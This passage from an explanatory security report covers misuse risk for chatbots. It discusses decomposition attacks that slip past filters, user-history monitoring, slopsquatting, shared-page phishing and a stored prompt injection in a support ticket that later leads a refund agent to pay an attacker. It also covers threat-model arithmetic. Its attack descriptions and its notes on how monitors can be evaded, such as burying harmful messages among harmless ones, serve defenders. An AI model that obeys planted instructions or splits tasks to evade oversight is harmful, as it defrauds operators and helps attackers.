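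The improved version also split questions into more parts, so training may not account for the whole gain. In separate checks, the researchers found that the trained model had become better at dividing questions but had not gained broader knowledge. Qwen learned this general skill from harmless examples and applied it to harmful tasks, but it still needed the strong model for the facts.

A filter can do very little about this, because the training examples are harmless by any reasonable standard. A provider might notice an account that requests hundreds of similar answers, but a teacher preparing exercises could request just as many.

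### Looking at the user instead of the message

Brown and colleagues also measured how well a filter detects decomposition when it classifies one message at a time. They used Llama Guard, a small open model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its score was the chance that it rates a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

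Llama Guard scored 0.71 on conventional bypasses. It scored 0.60 on decomposed questions, which is not much better than guessing. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. This test favoured the defender, because the training examples came from the same attacks that the filter was tested on.

The researchers then tried judging users by their history. The simplest version reads a user's most recent messages. It works if many of them are harmful, but an attacker can bury the harmful ones among ordinary questions until they drop out of view. A better version scores every message, keeps the 30 most suspicious for each user and gives them to a second model to judge together:

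| Model that makes the final judgement | Judging one message | Judging a user's most suspicious messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more from the history, probably because recognising a plan in 30 scattered questions takes more reasoning than recognising a forbidden topic. Stronger models may do even better, but a determined attacker could still raise the number of false alarms considerably by adding harmless messages.

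The users were simulated, with up to 400 messages each, and even their harmless messages came from technical exam questions. Most people's chats, about things like recipes and holidays, should be easier to recognise as harmless. Biology students and security researchers would look much more like the attackers and would probably account for a large share of the false alarms.

A provider also sees only what passes through its own service, and someone can spread a project over several accounts or companies. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the weak model handled the harmful step. An attacker can run that model on their own computer, so the provider of the strong model would have seen only harmless requests. Monitoring works best on people who do all their planning in one place, as the documented cases suggest some attackers do.

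### What happened after the alarm at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI already monitors users in this way. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within or across conversations. Automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. They can ban the user, look for the same person's other accounts and, if they find an imminent and credible risk to others, tell the police. Users can appeal against a ban. The document gives no figures for how many dangerous users OpenAI catches or how many innocent ones it flags.

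The first stage worked in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's systems flagged the 18-year-old's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and the company closed it. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning", according to Security Management. She then opened a second account on the same device and carried on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

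A better detector would not have changed the decision about the first account. A lower threshold for calling the police might have, and a check might have stopped her from opening the second account. The plaintiffs argue that local police would have recognised the danger, since they had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it. That is plausible, but identifying the dangerous person among many flagged users is easier after an attack than before one.

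### False alarms, reviewers and privacy

Most of a monitor's alarms are false, as with filters, because real threats are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are planning serious violence. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 80 dangerous users and 9,999 others, so about one flagged user in 126 would be dangerous. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing every flagged user would take about 1,680 hours, or a full working week for 42 people.

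A stricter monitor might catch only 50 of the 100 dangerous users but wrongly flag just 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 people. One person could then review everyone flagged in under five weeks, and about one in 21 of them would be dangerous.

The people doing this reading may already be overwhelmed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Police also need time to assess referrals. Meta told reporters that it contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, though we can't tell from that figure how many of the threats were real.

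Monitoring across conversations also requires a provider to store the conversations and link them to a person. Many users dislike this. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed, deep in a blog post about mental health, that its staff could pass threatening conversations to the police. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases*, critics fear that a false report could send armed officers to an innocent person's home. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it then couldn't direct them to help.

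A provider can reduce these drawbacks by keeping only the most suspicious messages, deleting them after a fixed period and requiring a person to read the context before anyone acts. The basic conflict remains, because a monitor that stores less is also easier to evade.

The pharmacy chain has less to gain from monitoring, because its customers don't log in and most of them ask only a question or two. It can at least have its filters check the whole conversation, not just the latest message. If a customer writes that she wants her husband unconscious and then asks which common medicines cause drowsiness, the chatbot's response to the question should take the first message into account.

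## What can go wrong after the text leaves the conversation?

A content filter can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, but not what a web page, a program or a reader does with it afterwards. Security engineers therefore treat a model's output as untrusted input to whatever uses it next, as they would text typed by a stranger. Some harm happens immediately, when something displays, installs or runs the text, and some happens months later, when a different system finds the text in storage.

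### A web page that runs the reply

Web pages contain tags, which are short codes in angle brackets that control how the browser handles text, such as `<b>` for bold. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how to make a word bold on a website, and the model correctly writes out the tag. A well-built chat page displays the tag as text, but a badly built one inserts the reply directly into the page's code, so the customer sees a bold word and no tag.

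The customer has lost nothing, but a script tag would get through in the same way, and the browser would run the code inside it. An attacker could use that code to read the conversation or act in the customer's account. The code would have the same permissions as the pharmacy's own code because it arrived as part of the pharmacy's page. Engineers call this flaw cross-site scripting.

A customer who asks the chatbot for such code can affect only their own window. The flaw becomes serious when one person supplies the code and another person's browser runs it. An attacker could hide instructions in a page that a customer pastes into the chat, or put the code in their own conversation and wait for a staff member to open that conversation in the log viewer, where the code would run with the staff member's permissions.

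The standard fix, which long predates chatbots, is for the application to replace each angle bracket in a reply, before displaying it, with a code that the browser shows as a bracket but doesn't treat as part of a tag. If the page needs formatting, the application can allow a few harmless tags and remove the rest. Showing only plain text is simpler and also stops the image leaks. The pharmacy can test for the problem by asking the question about bold text and checking the answer in both the chat window and the log viewer. A bold word is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that scripts would run, because the page may allow that tag and block others.

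### A package that the model invented

Programmers usually download some of their code as packages, which are ready-made components from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package to either registry. When models write code, they often recommend packages, some of which don't exist. In an attack called "slopsquatting", an attacker collects these invented names by asking a model programming questions, then registers a malicious package under one of them. A developer who later gets that name from a model and installs the package will run the attacker's code.

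Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. They counted 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that didn't exist. To test whether these errors were random, they reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and did not recur in 39%. An attacker would want the names that recur, because other developers are likely to get them too.

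Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, released by mid-2024 | Five, released from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of packages named | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6% to 5.0% |
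| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python |
| Overlap between models | 81% of invented names came from one model only | All five models invented the same 104 names |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took names only from the code and install commands. The open model in Churilov's test did about as well as the commercial ones, a big improvement on 2024. But the lowest rate barely changed, from 3.59% in the older study to 3.63% in the newer one. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates and 127 shared names, partly because they counted some correct code as errors.

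Churilov also found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. His list of names invented by all five models was accidentally public during that time, but people registered names on it no more often than unpublished ones. The comparison was too small to detect a rise from about 1% to anything below 10.5%, so publication may still have had a modest effect.

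These figures give a rough estimate of a developer's risk. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.75% of answers contained an invented name, so a developer who asks 100 such questions has about a 94% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9725^100), assuming the answers are independent. But if someone registers only 1.1% of those names, about 3 answers in 10,000 would contain a registered one, and not all of those packages would be malicious. The true figure could be higher, because attackers can choose the names that models repeat most. They can also find these names cheaply, since Churilov estimates that a search like his costs about $1,160, or roughly 50 cents per invented name.

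Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, since a successful attacker will have published it. The check can also mislead a developer when there is no attacker. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files when the developer wanted `tabula-py`. `tabula` exists, but it formats text tables and has had no release since 2012. The rates in the table leave out such mistakes because the package is real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

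Attackers seem to have noticed the opportunity. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, August 2026) reported that a campaign had put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under plausible names like those that models invent. The resemblance doesn't prove that any victim got a name from a chatbot. The code ran as soon as a project imported the package, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it. A company is safer if its developers can install only approved packages and someone checks each package's publisher, age and source code before approving it.

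A lack of tools makes this problem worse, because a text-only model can't look a name up in the registry. Churilov suggests that letting a model retrieve registry information could eliminate invented names. But if the model can also install packages, the developer may never see the name and question it. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes research that exploited invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

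### Code that works but isn't safe

Suppose a developer at the pharmacy chain asks a text-only model for a page that finds the nearest branch. The model's code puts the town that a customer types directly into a database query. The page works for every town in the country, but someone who types a fragment of query language instead might make the database return other records. The safe version sends the town separately from the query, marked as data, and a developer in a hurry may not notice the difference.

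Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which early code-writing models produced code with well-known weaknesses 40% of the time. That figure is too old to apply to current models. They also cite evidence that programmers with AI help wrote less secure code and had a false sense of security about it. Better models may not eliminate this overconfidence, since people have less reason to check code that usually works.

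The model can't test its code or see the rest of the system, and a page that is safe for ten employees may be dangerous on the open internet. The developer therefore has to arrange the checks, which should include a review by another person, a scan for common weaknesses and tests with hostile input.

### A shared page on a trusted address

Many chat applications let users publish a conversation as a web page. Because the page is on the provider's own domain, an attacker can use it to make instructions look official. A victim who follows the instructions takes actions that neither the model nor the page could take alone.

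Push Security found a shared Claude conversation disguised as a guide to installing Claude Code on a Mac. The guide, presented as coming from "Apple Support", contained a command that downloaded and ran malware. In a related attack on ChatGPT users, criminals used a feature that displays code as a working page to imitate ChatGPT and send visitors to a fake download, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*. Push Security also found that the download address showed an automated scanner only a harmless company website, so such scanners could easily miss the attack.

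Advertisements bring victims to these pages. Trend Micro tracked a campaign whose operators bought Google ads and imitated at least six brands, including ChatGPT Codex and Claude. They targeted people looking for AI programming tools, who are used to copying commands into a terminal. After Trend Micro reported the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, disabled the shared conversations and began adding protections to the sharing feature.

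ChatGPT labels a shared page as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user, but Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* warns that a less careful visitor might still trust a neat guide on a well-known site. Kaspersky also points out that criminals have long exploited Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub in the same way. The basic problem is that a company publishes a stranger's text under its own name.

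The pharmacy has little reason to offer shared pages. If it offered them, someone could get the chatbot to write a fake recall notice, then send customers a link to it on the pharmacy's real website. If the pharmacy has a good reason to add sharing, it should host the pages at a separate address, show a prominent warning and make the links expire.

### Assume the model can output anything

The essay *Security testing a chatbot* describes a demonstration by the data company Snowflake in which users ask questions about business records in plain English. The application gives the model a description of the database tables, the model writes a query, and the application runs it. The model only writes text, but the system can read the database and perhaps change it. It would be a serious mistake for an operator to call this chatbot "text-only" because the model has no tools.

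The essay recommends a rule it calls "assume jailbreak". A designer should assume an attacker can make the model write any query, then ask what would happen if the application ran it. The rule also covers invented facts, hidden instructions and ordinary errors, so "assume the model can output anything" is a better name. The designer doesn't need to predict what would cause the bad output.

A system prompt that forbids dangerous queries gives only weak protection. The essay compares it to an online form that checks entries in the customer's browser, where the customer can switch the check off. The stronger controls are in ordinary software outside the model:

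| Where the text goes | What it could do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or log viewer | Run code in the reader's browser | Display it as text, or allow only a few tags |
| Database | Read, change or delete records | Use an account that can read only the necessary tables, and limit the cost of each query |
| Spreadsheet | Turn a cell into a formula | Store every cell as text |
| Package installer | Install malware | Allow only approved packages |
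| Terminal or other program | Run commands | Use an isolated computer with no passwords or private data |
| Message to customers | Give wrong advice in the company's name | Have a member of staff approve it |
| Another model | Act as an instruction | Limit what that model can do without approval |

The rule also makes testing easier. A tester can replace the model with a small program that always returns the worst text they can think of, then see whether the controls stop it. The tester doesn't have to find a bypass first, and the results remain valid if someone discovers a new one.

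The rule and OWASP's similar advice offer little protection when the reader wants a harmful answer or trusts a wrong one. The controls can also make a product less useful. For example, if a product's database account can read only three tables, the product can't answer a reasonable question about a fourth.

### A support ticket that an agent reads later

Text can stay harmless for months and become dangerous when a new system reads it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot starts writing summaries of complaints for the support desk:

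1. A stranger complains to the chatbot about a late order. In the middle of the complaint, he includes a sentence addressed to an automated assistant, telling it to treat his refund as already approved.
2. The chatbot has no tools and can't refund anything. It writes a summary and repeats the sentence.
3. The application saves the summary as a ticket and records the author as "AI assistant".
4. A member of staff can't find the order and closes the ticket, but the text stays in the database.
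5. Eight months later, the chain buys an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can search old tickets for similar cases and issue small refunds.
6. The stranger emails about a late order. The agent's search finds his old ticket, and the software adds the text to the agent's prompt.
7. The agent follows the sentence and pays him.

The stranger didn't need to bypass a content filter, and an assessor who rated the chatbot low-risk in the first month would have been right. The text also gained credibility, because by step 3 the stranger's words looked like the company's own summary.

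The chain could interrupt this sequence at several steps. Filtering the summary at step 2 might help, but a sentence about a refund looks normal in a complaint. It is more useful to record at step 3 that the text came from an unverified customer, because the agent's software can then treat it as untrusted. The strongest control is at step 7, where ordinary software can block the payment unless the order exists and a member of staff has approved the refund. This check works even if the agent follows the hidden sentence.

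Even rare tickets of this kind can cause trouble. Suppose one in 10,000 old tickets contains an instruction, and the agent reads five tickets for each of 2,000 emails a day. If the search chose tickets at random, the agent would read about one such instruction a day. An attacker can make the search more likely to return his own ticket by sending an email that resembles it.

A similar sequence has already happened without an attacker. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written instruction files for AI agents to a public code repository. At least two of the files included a command to run react-codeshift, a package that didn't exist. The model had apparently merged the names of two real packages. People copied the files, one user translated them into Japanese, and by January 2026 the invented name appeared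 in 237 repositories.

Eriksen, of the security firm Aikido, then registered the name himself with an empty package. Downloads fell from about 74 on the first day to between one and four a day. He attributes the continuing downloads to agents following the instructions, since downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero. Download counts don't show who or what made each request, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on at least some of those computers.

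### Changes that make an old assessment wrong

In the support desk example, the important change was the purchase of a different product, which the chatbot's team might not have heard about. An assessment of a chatbot should therefore list every place that stores its output, and whoever owns each one should know that the text is untrusted. Changes to the chatbot matter too, since a hidden instruction can do much more damage once the pharmacy adds memory or a prescription lookup tool.

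Replacing the model can also make old test results outdated, even when the new model comes from the same company. Churilov compared the names invented by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that only 17.6% of the distinct names came from both, so a list of bad names collected from one model would miss most of the other's.

An operator may not know that the model has changed. Churilov sent his requests to a general model name that was supposed to point to DeepSeek V3.2, but data returned in the same period identified the model as V4-Flash. DeepSeek doesn't let customers fix the version, so the model may have changed during his tests or soon after. The pharmacy should choose a provider that offers fixed versions, record the version with each test result and repeat the main tests before switching to a new one.

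Publishing a model's weights causes a more lasting change. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. If the pharmacy's chatbot uses such a model, attackers can also practise on their own copy. They could test thousands of hidden instructions in private and use only the most effective one against the pharmacy, so its alerts would have no failed attempts to detect.

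### Removing knowledge instead of filtering it

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to address this problem by changing what its model learned. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). NIST reports that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits in British and American government tests.

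During K3.1 Pro's training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of its choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

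| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

If Moonshot had kept the material and trained the model to refuse, the refusals might have blocked nearly every such request on its own website. But anyone who removed the refusals from a downloaded copy would have had the 90.5% model. Moonshot removed the material instead, so that person gets the 81% model. The reduction is small, but it is harder to undo than refusals because the person would have to find a way to supply the missing training.

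The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points), probably because exploiting a flaw depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal should work much better for isolated facts. However skilled a model is, it can't work out a particular customer's phone number that was never in its training data.

A determined user could restore some of what Moonshot removed by giving the model public security textbooks. The model can read about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. Someone with more money could train a copy on the same kind of material. Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much either method would recover, which matters for deciding whether removal is worth the effort. Removal also takes some ability away from defenders, which a filter that checks who is asking could avoid.

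Moonshot said it did not want an open model to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The scores partly support this, since the released version did slightly worse than DeepSeek's open model and the uncut version would have done better. But this baseline moves, like the one used for scoring bypasses. An open model that solves 81% of these tasks is still a major change from one that solves a third.

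### When to assess the system again

- A program starts to display, store or run the model's output somewhere new, including a staff log viewer or a spreadsheet.
- The chatbot gains a tool, memory, file uploads, link previews or a way to share conversations.
- Another system, especially one with tools, gets access to old conversations, tickets or summaries.
- The provider replaces the model, changes its settings or can't confirm which version is running.
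- The developer publishes the weights of the model or of a close relative.
- Someone changes the system prompt, the content filters or the limits on messages per user.
- The chatbot reaches new users, such as children, or starts to cover a new subject.
- The facts behind its answers change. For the pharmacy, this includes new guidance on doses and the recall of a medicine.
- Researchers publish a bypass that works on the model, or a similar product has a serious incident.
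- A fixed period passes without any of these events. Six months is a reasonable choice for a customer chatbot, because attackers' methods and competing models may have changed even if the chatbot hasn't.

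## How do these parts fit into one threat model?

A company that has tested its chatbot for leaks, bypasses and misuse of ordinary answers still has to decide which problems to fix first and which to leave. A threat model helps by tracing each harm from the model's text to the person it hurts. The procedure below is simple enough for the pharmacy chain to use. Developers of the largest models need a more elaborate version. Several organisations have published guidance on how to carry out the steps.

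### Eight steps

1. Confirm the isolation. If the chat page or the staff log viewer contacts an outside server when it displays an answer, the chain fixes that first, because the later steps assume that text leaves only when a person or program the chain knows about takes it.
2. List the people the chatbot could hurt. They include customers, their children, staff who read the logs, and people who have never opened the website.
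3. Describe the adversaries by skill and patience. A bored teenager may try for ten minutes, while a jealous husband with no technical skill may come back every evening for a month. A professional fraudster may have both skill and time. The list should also include people who mean no harm, such as a father who trusts a wrong dose.
4. Draw each route to harm as a chain of events, including those outside the chat, and mark the events that the model makes easier.
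5. Estimate how likely each route is and how much uplift the model gives. Each estimate should be a range, with a note of whether it comes from a test, an incident or somebody's judgement.
6. Choose controls for each route, starting with whatever prevents the most harm for its cost.
7. State the residual risk, which is what remains with the controls in place, and name the person who accepted it.
8. Set a date for the next review, and list the changes that would bring it forward.

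Mapping each step from the chatbot's answer to the harm often changes which control to choose. If a husband uses an answer about drowsiness to sedate his wife, the chatbot has helped only with choosing the medicine. A pharmacist who asks about an odd purchase may prevent more harm than any filter could.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, follows the same reasoning and notes that controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model does. The guidance is voluntary and covers large general-purpose models that could help with seriously dangerous tasks. NIST released the second draft in January 2025, and the consultation on it closed on March 15, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The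 page lists the comments as being processed from that date.

NIST sets developers seven objectives: identify the misuse risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and publish how they do all this. For the first objective, developers write "threat profiles" that describe a harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. Developers then estimate the marginal risk for each profile.

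A developer should write these profiles before training. It has no model to test at that stage, so it can base its first estimates on "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities, and correct those estimates once it has test results from its own model.

A red team, the people a developer recruits to break its own safeguards, rarely has the same time and resources as a real attacker. NIST also suggests that developers compensate by giving testers extra access or an easier task. If the testers still fail, the result is more convincing than a failure under realistic conditions.

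The guidance has two gaps for an operator like the pharmacy. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it doesn't address a wrong dose that nobody intended. It is also written mainly for the companies that train models. NIST advises a company that builds on someone else's model to start from the developer's risk information and concentrate on reducing risk before release and monitoring afterwards. That works only if the developer shares enough information.

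### From a red team's hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge from red-team results whether a model is safe to release. A red team can report that it needed 60 days to get a set of blocked answers, but a developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the risk is low enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

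Their calculation concerns novices who spend at least two weeks on one kind of attack. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of people who try each year, and D is the average damage if one of them succeeds. f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries. A developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without any model, and the difference is the uplift.

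The calculation treats filters as a delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so the attack takes 20 days with an unfiltered model. If the red team needed 60 extra days to get 100 answers past the filters, the novice needs 80 days in total. Suppose also that 100 people a year would spend 20 days on the attack but only ten of them would spend 80, and that anyone who gets all the answers has a 5% chance of causing the harm. The unfiltered model then leads to five harms a year and the filtered one to 0.5. If 0.2 harms a year would have happened without any model, the filters cut the uplift from 4.8 harms a year to 0.3.

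To account for bans, Clymer and colleagues would leave the red team's accounts open, tell each tester when the system would have banned them, and add the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. Actually banning the testers each time would leave them little time to look for bypasses.

The safety case then rests on three main claims: that no other route in the same class could push the risk over the limit, that the safeguards keep this route below it, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. Indirect misuse could undermine the first, because a developer that has tested only the requests its filters should block has no evidence about people who use answers the filters allow, or who split a task into harmless parts.

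The developer also promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal bypass suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit because each attack takes a long time. This reasoning fails for quick harms, since someone who needs one answer from the pharmacy's chatbot can act on it the same evening. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

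### A worked example

A simpler calculation is enough to compare routes. The figures here are invented for illustration, except the 1.4% success rate, which matches Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse.

Suppose 1,000 malicious users each make 50 attempts a year to get past a model's filters. If attempts are independent, each user has about a 51% chance of at least one success. A successful bypass raises a user's chance of completing a harm by 0.1 percentage points, so this route causes 1,000 × 0.51 × 0.001 ≈ 0.51 extra harms a year. Another 0.2 come from people who need no bypass. The developer then improves its filters until only 0.1% of attempts succeed.

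| | Original filters | Better filters |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Users who get through at least once | 506 | 49 |
| Harms a year through a bypass | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Harms a year without a bypass | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.71 | 0.25 |

A total of 0.71 means about seven harms in ten years. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 51% (1 − e^−0.71), and the better filters lower it to 22%.

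The filters let through one-fourteenth as many attempts, but total harms fall by only 65%. Ordinary answers account for four-fifths of the remaining harms. Even perfect filters would prevent only 0.05 more harms a year, whereas halving the harms from ordinary answers would prevent 0.10. The total would fall by less than the table shows if some people stopped by the filters switch to ordinary questions.

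### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, with the original filters in place.

| Input | Starting value | Total if ten times lower | Total if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 0.25 | 5.26 |
| Added chance of harm after a bypass | 0.1% | 0.25 | 5.26 |
| Harms a year without a bypass | 0.2 | 0.53 | 2.51 |
| Attempts per user | 50 | 0.27 | 1.20 |
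| Success per attempt | 1.4% | 0.27 | 1.20 |

Underestimates matter most for the number of malicious users and the added chance of harm. More attempts or weaker filters can't increase the harm as much, because half the users already get through. Even if all 1,000 did, the bypass route would cause only one harm a year. Ten times as many malicious users would bring the total to 7.1 harms a year if the route without a bypass also grew with the number of users.

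Testers can measure fairly well how often attempts to bypass the filters succeed. They know much less about how many people want to cause harm and how many of those people would manage it. A developer could therefore spend heavily on measuring its filters more precisely and barely narrow its estimate of the total harm.

The assumption that attempts are independent isn't in the table, but it can matter more than any of the inputs. If 1.4% of users have a bypass that always works and nobody else succeeds, the measured rate is still 1.4%. But only 14 people get through, and the bypass route causes 0.014 harms a year instead of 0.51. If one of the 14 then posts the bypass on a forum, the yearly figure could rise to 1.0.

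### Which control closes which route

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards its member companies use or are studying, along with their known limits. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) covers much of the same material and adds evaluations before release. These evaluations don't prevent misuse directly, but their results help developers choose the other safeguards.

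For a text-only model, it is useful to compare controls by the routes each one closes. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections and the Forum's account.

| Control | Blocked answers obtained by a bypass | Harm from ordinary answers | Later use of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Strong, until someone finds a bypass | Weak, because each message looks harmless | Very little |
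| Account monitoring | Good against a long search, poor against a copied bypass | The best available, with many false alarms | None |
| Identity checks | Make bans harder to evade | Help to link a person's accounts | None |
| Removal of knowledge from training | Useful even after a bypass | Little, since the model needs ordinary knowledge | Still works on downloaded copies |
| Safe output handling | None if the reader wants the answer | None if the reader wants the answer | Strong against programs that would run the text |

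Most classifiers analyze only the text, but the Forum also describes classifiers called probes, which analyze the model's internal calculations while it writes. Probes take little compute to run and may detect a problem when the text looks innocent, but they usually need retraining for each new version of the model.

Even after a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, a model may work out the same methods from the harmless facts that remain. The Forum therefore recommends combining data removal with other controls.

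The Forum describes programs that scan generated code for known insecure patterns before anyone uses the code. These scanners are fast and give the same result every time, but they can miss a flaw that depends on the rest of the system.

In the worked example, bans and identity checks depend on each other. If the provider bans users after five failed attempts and nobody returns, harms from the bypass route fall from 0.51 to 0.07 a year, nearly as low as with the better filters. But if every banned user opens two more accounts, each user gets 15 attempts, and the figure rises to 0.19. An identity check that stopped the extra accounts would prevent the additional 0.12 harms a year, but it would prevent none if the provider never noticed the failed attempts.

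Controls can also fail together. If two classifiers each stop 90% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get through both. If they miss the same requests, 10% get through, and the second classifier adds no protection. The Forum recommends testing each safeguard separately to find the weak one, then testing them together.

The pharmacy chain's choices are simpler. Its provider runs the main classifiers and decides what goes into training. Identity checks would drive away customers who want to ask about embarrassing symptoms. The chain can still display answers as plain text, apply the filters to whole conversations, and limit the number of messages per visitor. It can also have a pharmacist approve the chatbot's standard answers about doses, which would reduce a harm that none of the controls in the table was designed to address.

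### What the EU code requires

Some developers have a legal reason to model risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and to model how those risks could lead to harm. Measure 3.3 of the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define this and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

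The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the pharmacy chain, which rents a model for its website, has no duty under it. Even those providers can choose not to sign, because they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

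### Are the numbers worth having?

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They favour quantifying risk because, they argue, a company otherwise can't compare risks in different fields, judge how much a safeguard achieves or enforce a limit. For example, many companies have promised to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift", but that phrase doesn't define when a model has reached the limit. They also find that building a risk model helps even before anyone has filled in the numbers, because people have to write down their assumptions.

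The objection is that the important numbers are guesses. Jackson and colleagues take it seriously and supply much of the evidence for it:

- Data are scarce. Incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed, and benchmark scores show that a model can do something without showing how often anyone would use it to cause harm.
- Few experts understand both AI and the field at risk. Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for them, but then AI systems are estimating the dangers of AI systems.
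- Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophes that have not happened.
- Inputs affect one another. Five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Most risk models treat them all as independent.
- Small changes in the assumptions can swing the result, and a more detailed model may only look more accurate.

The worked example has most of these faults. If the number of malicious users and the added chance of harm are both ten times too low, the bypass route causes about 51 harms a year instead of 0.51. Both numbers may also be related to persistence, since people patient enough to make 50 attempts are probably more likely to finish what they started.

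An experiment couldn't easily measure the added chance of harm either. At a success rate of 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. They could instead divide the task into steps and test each one. Three steps that each succeed 10% of the time also give an overall rate of 0.1%, and 150 people are enough to measure a 10% rate reasonably well. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking parts of a model in this way, but multiplying the steps' success rates again requires assuming that the steps are independent.

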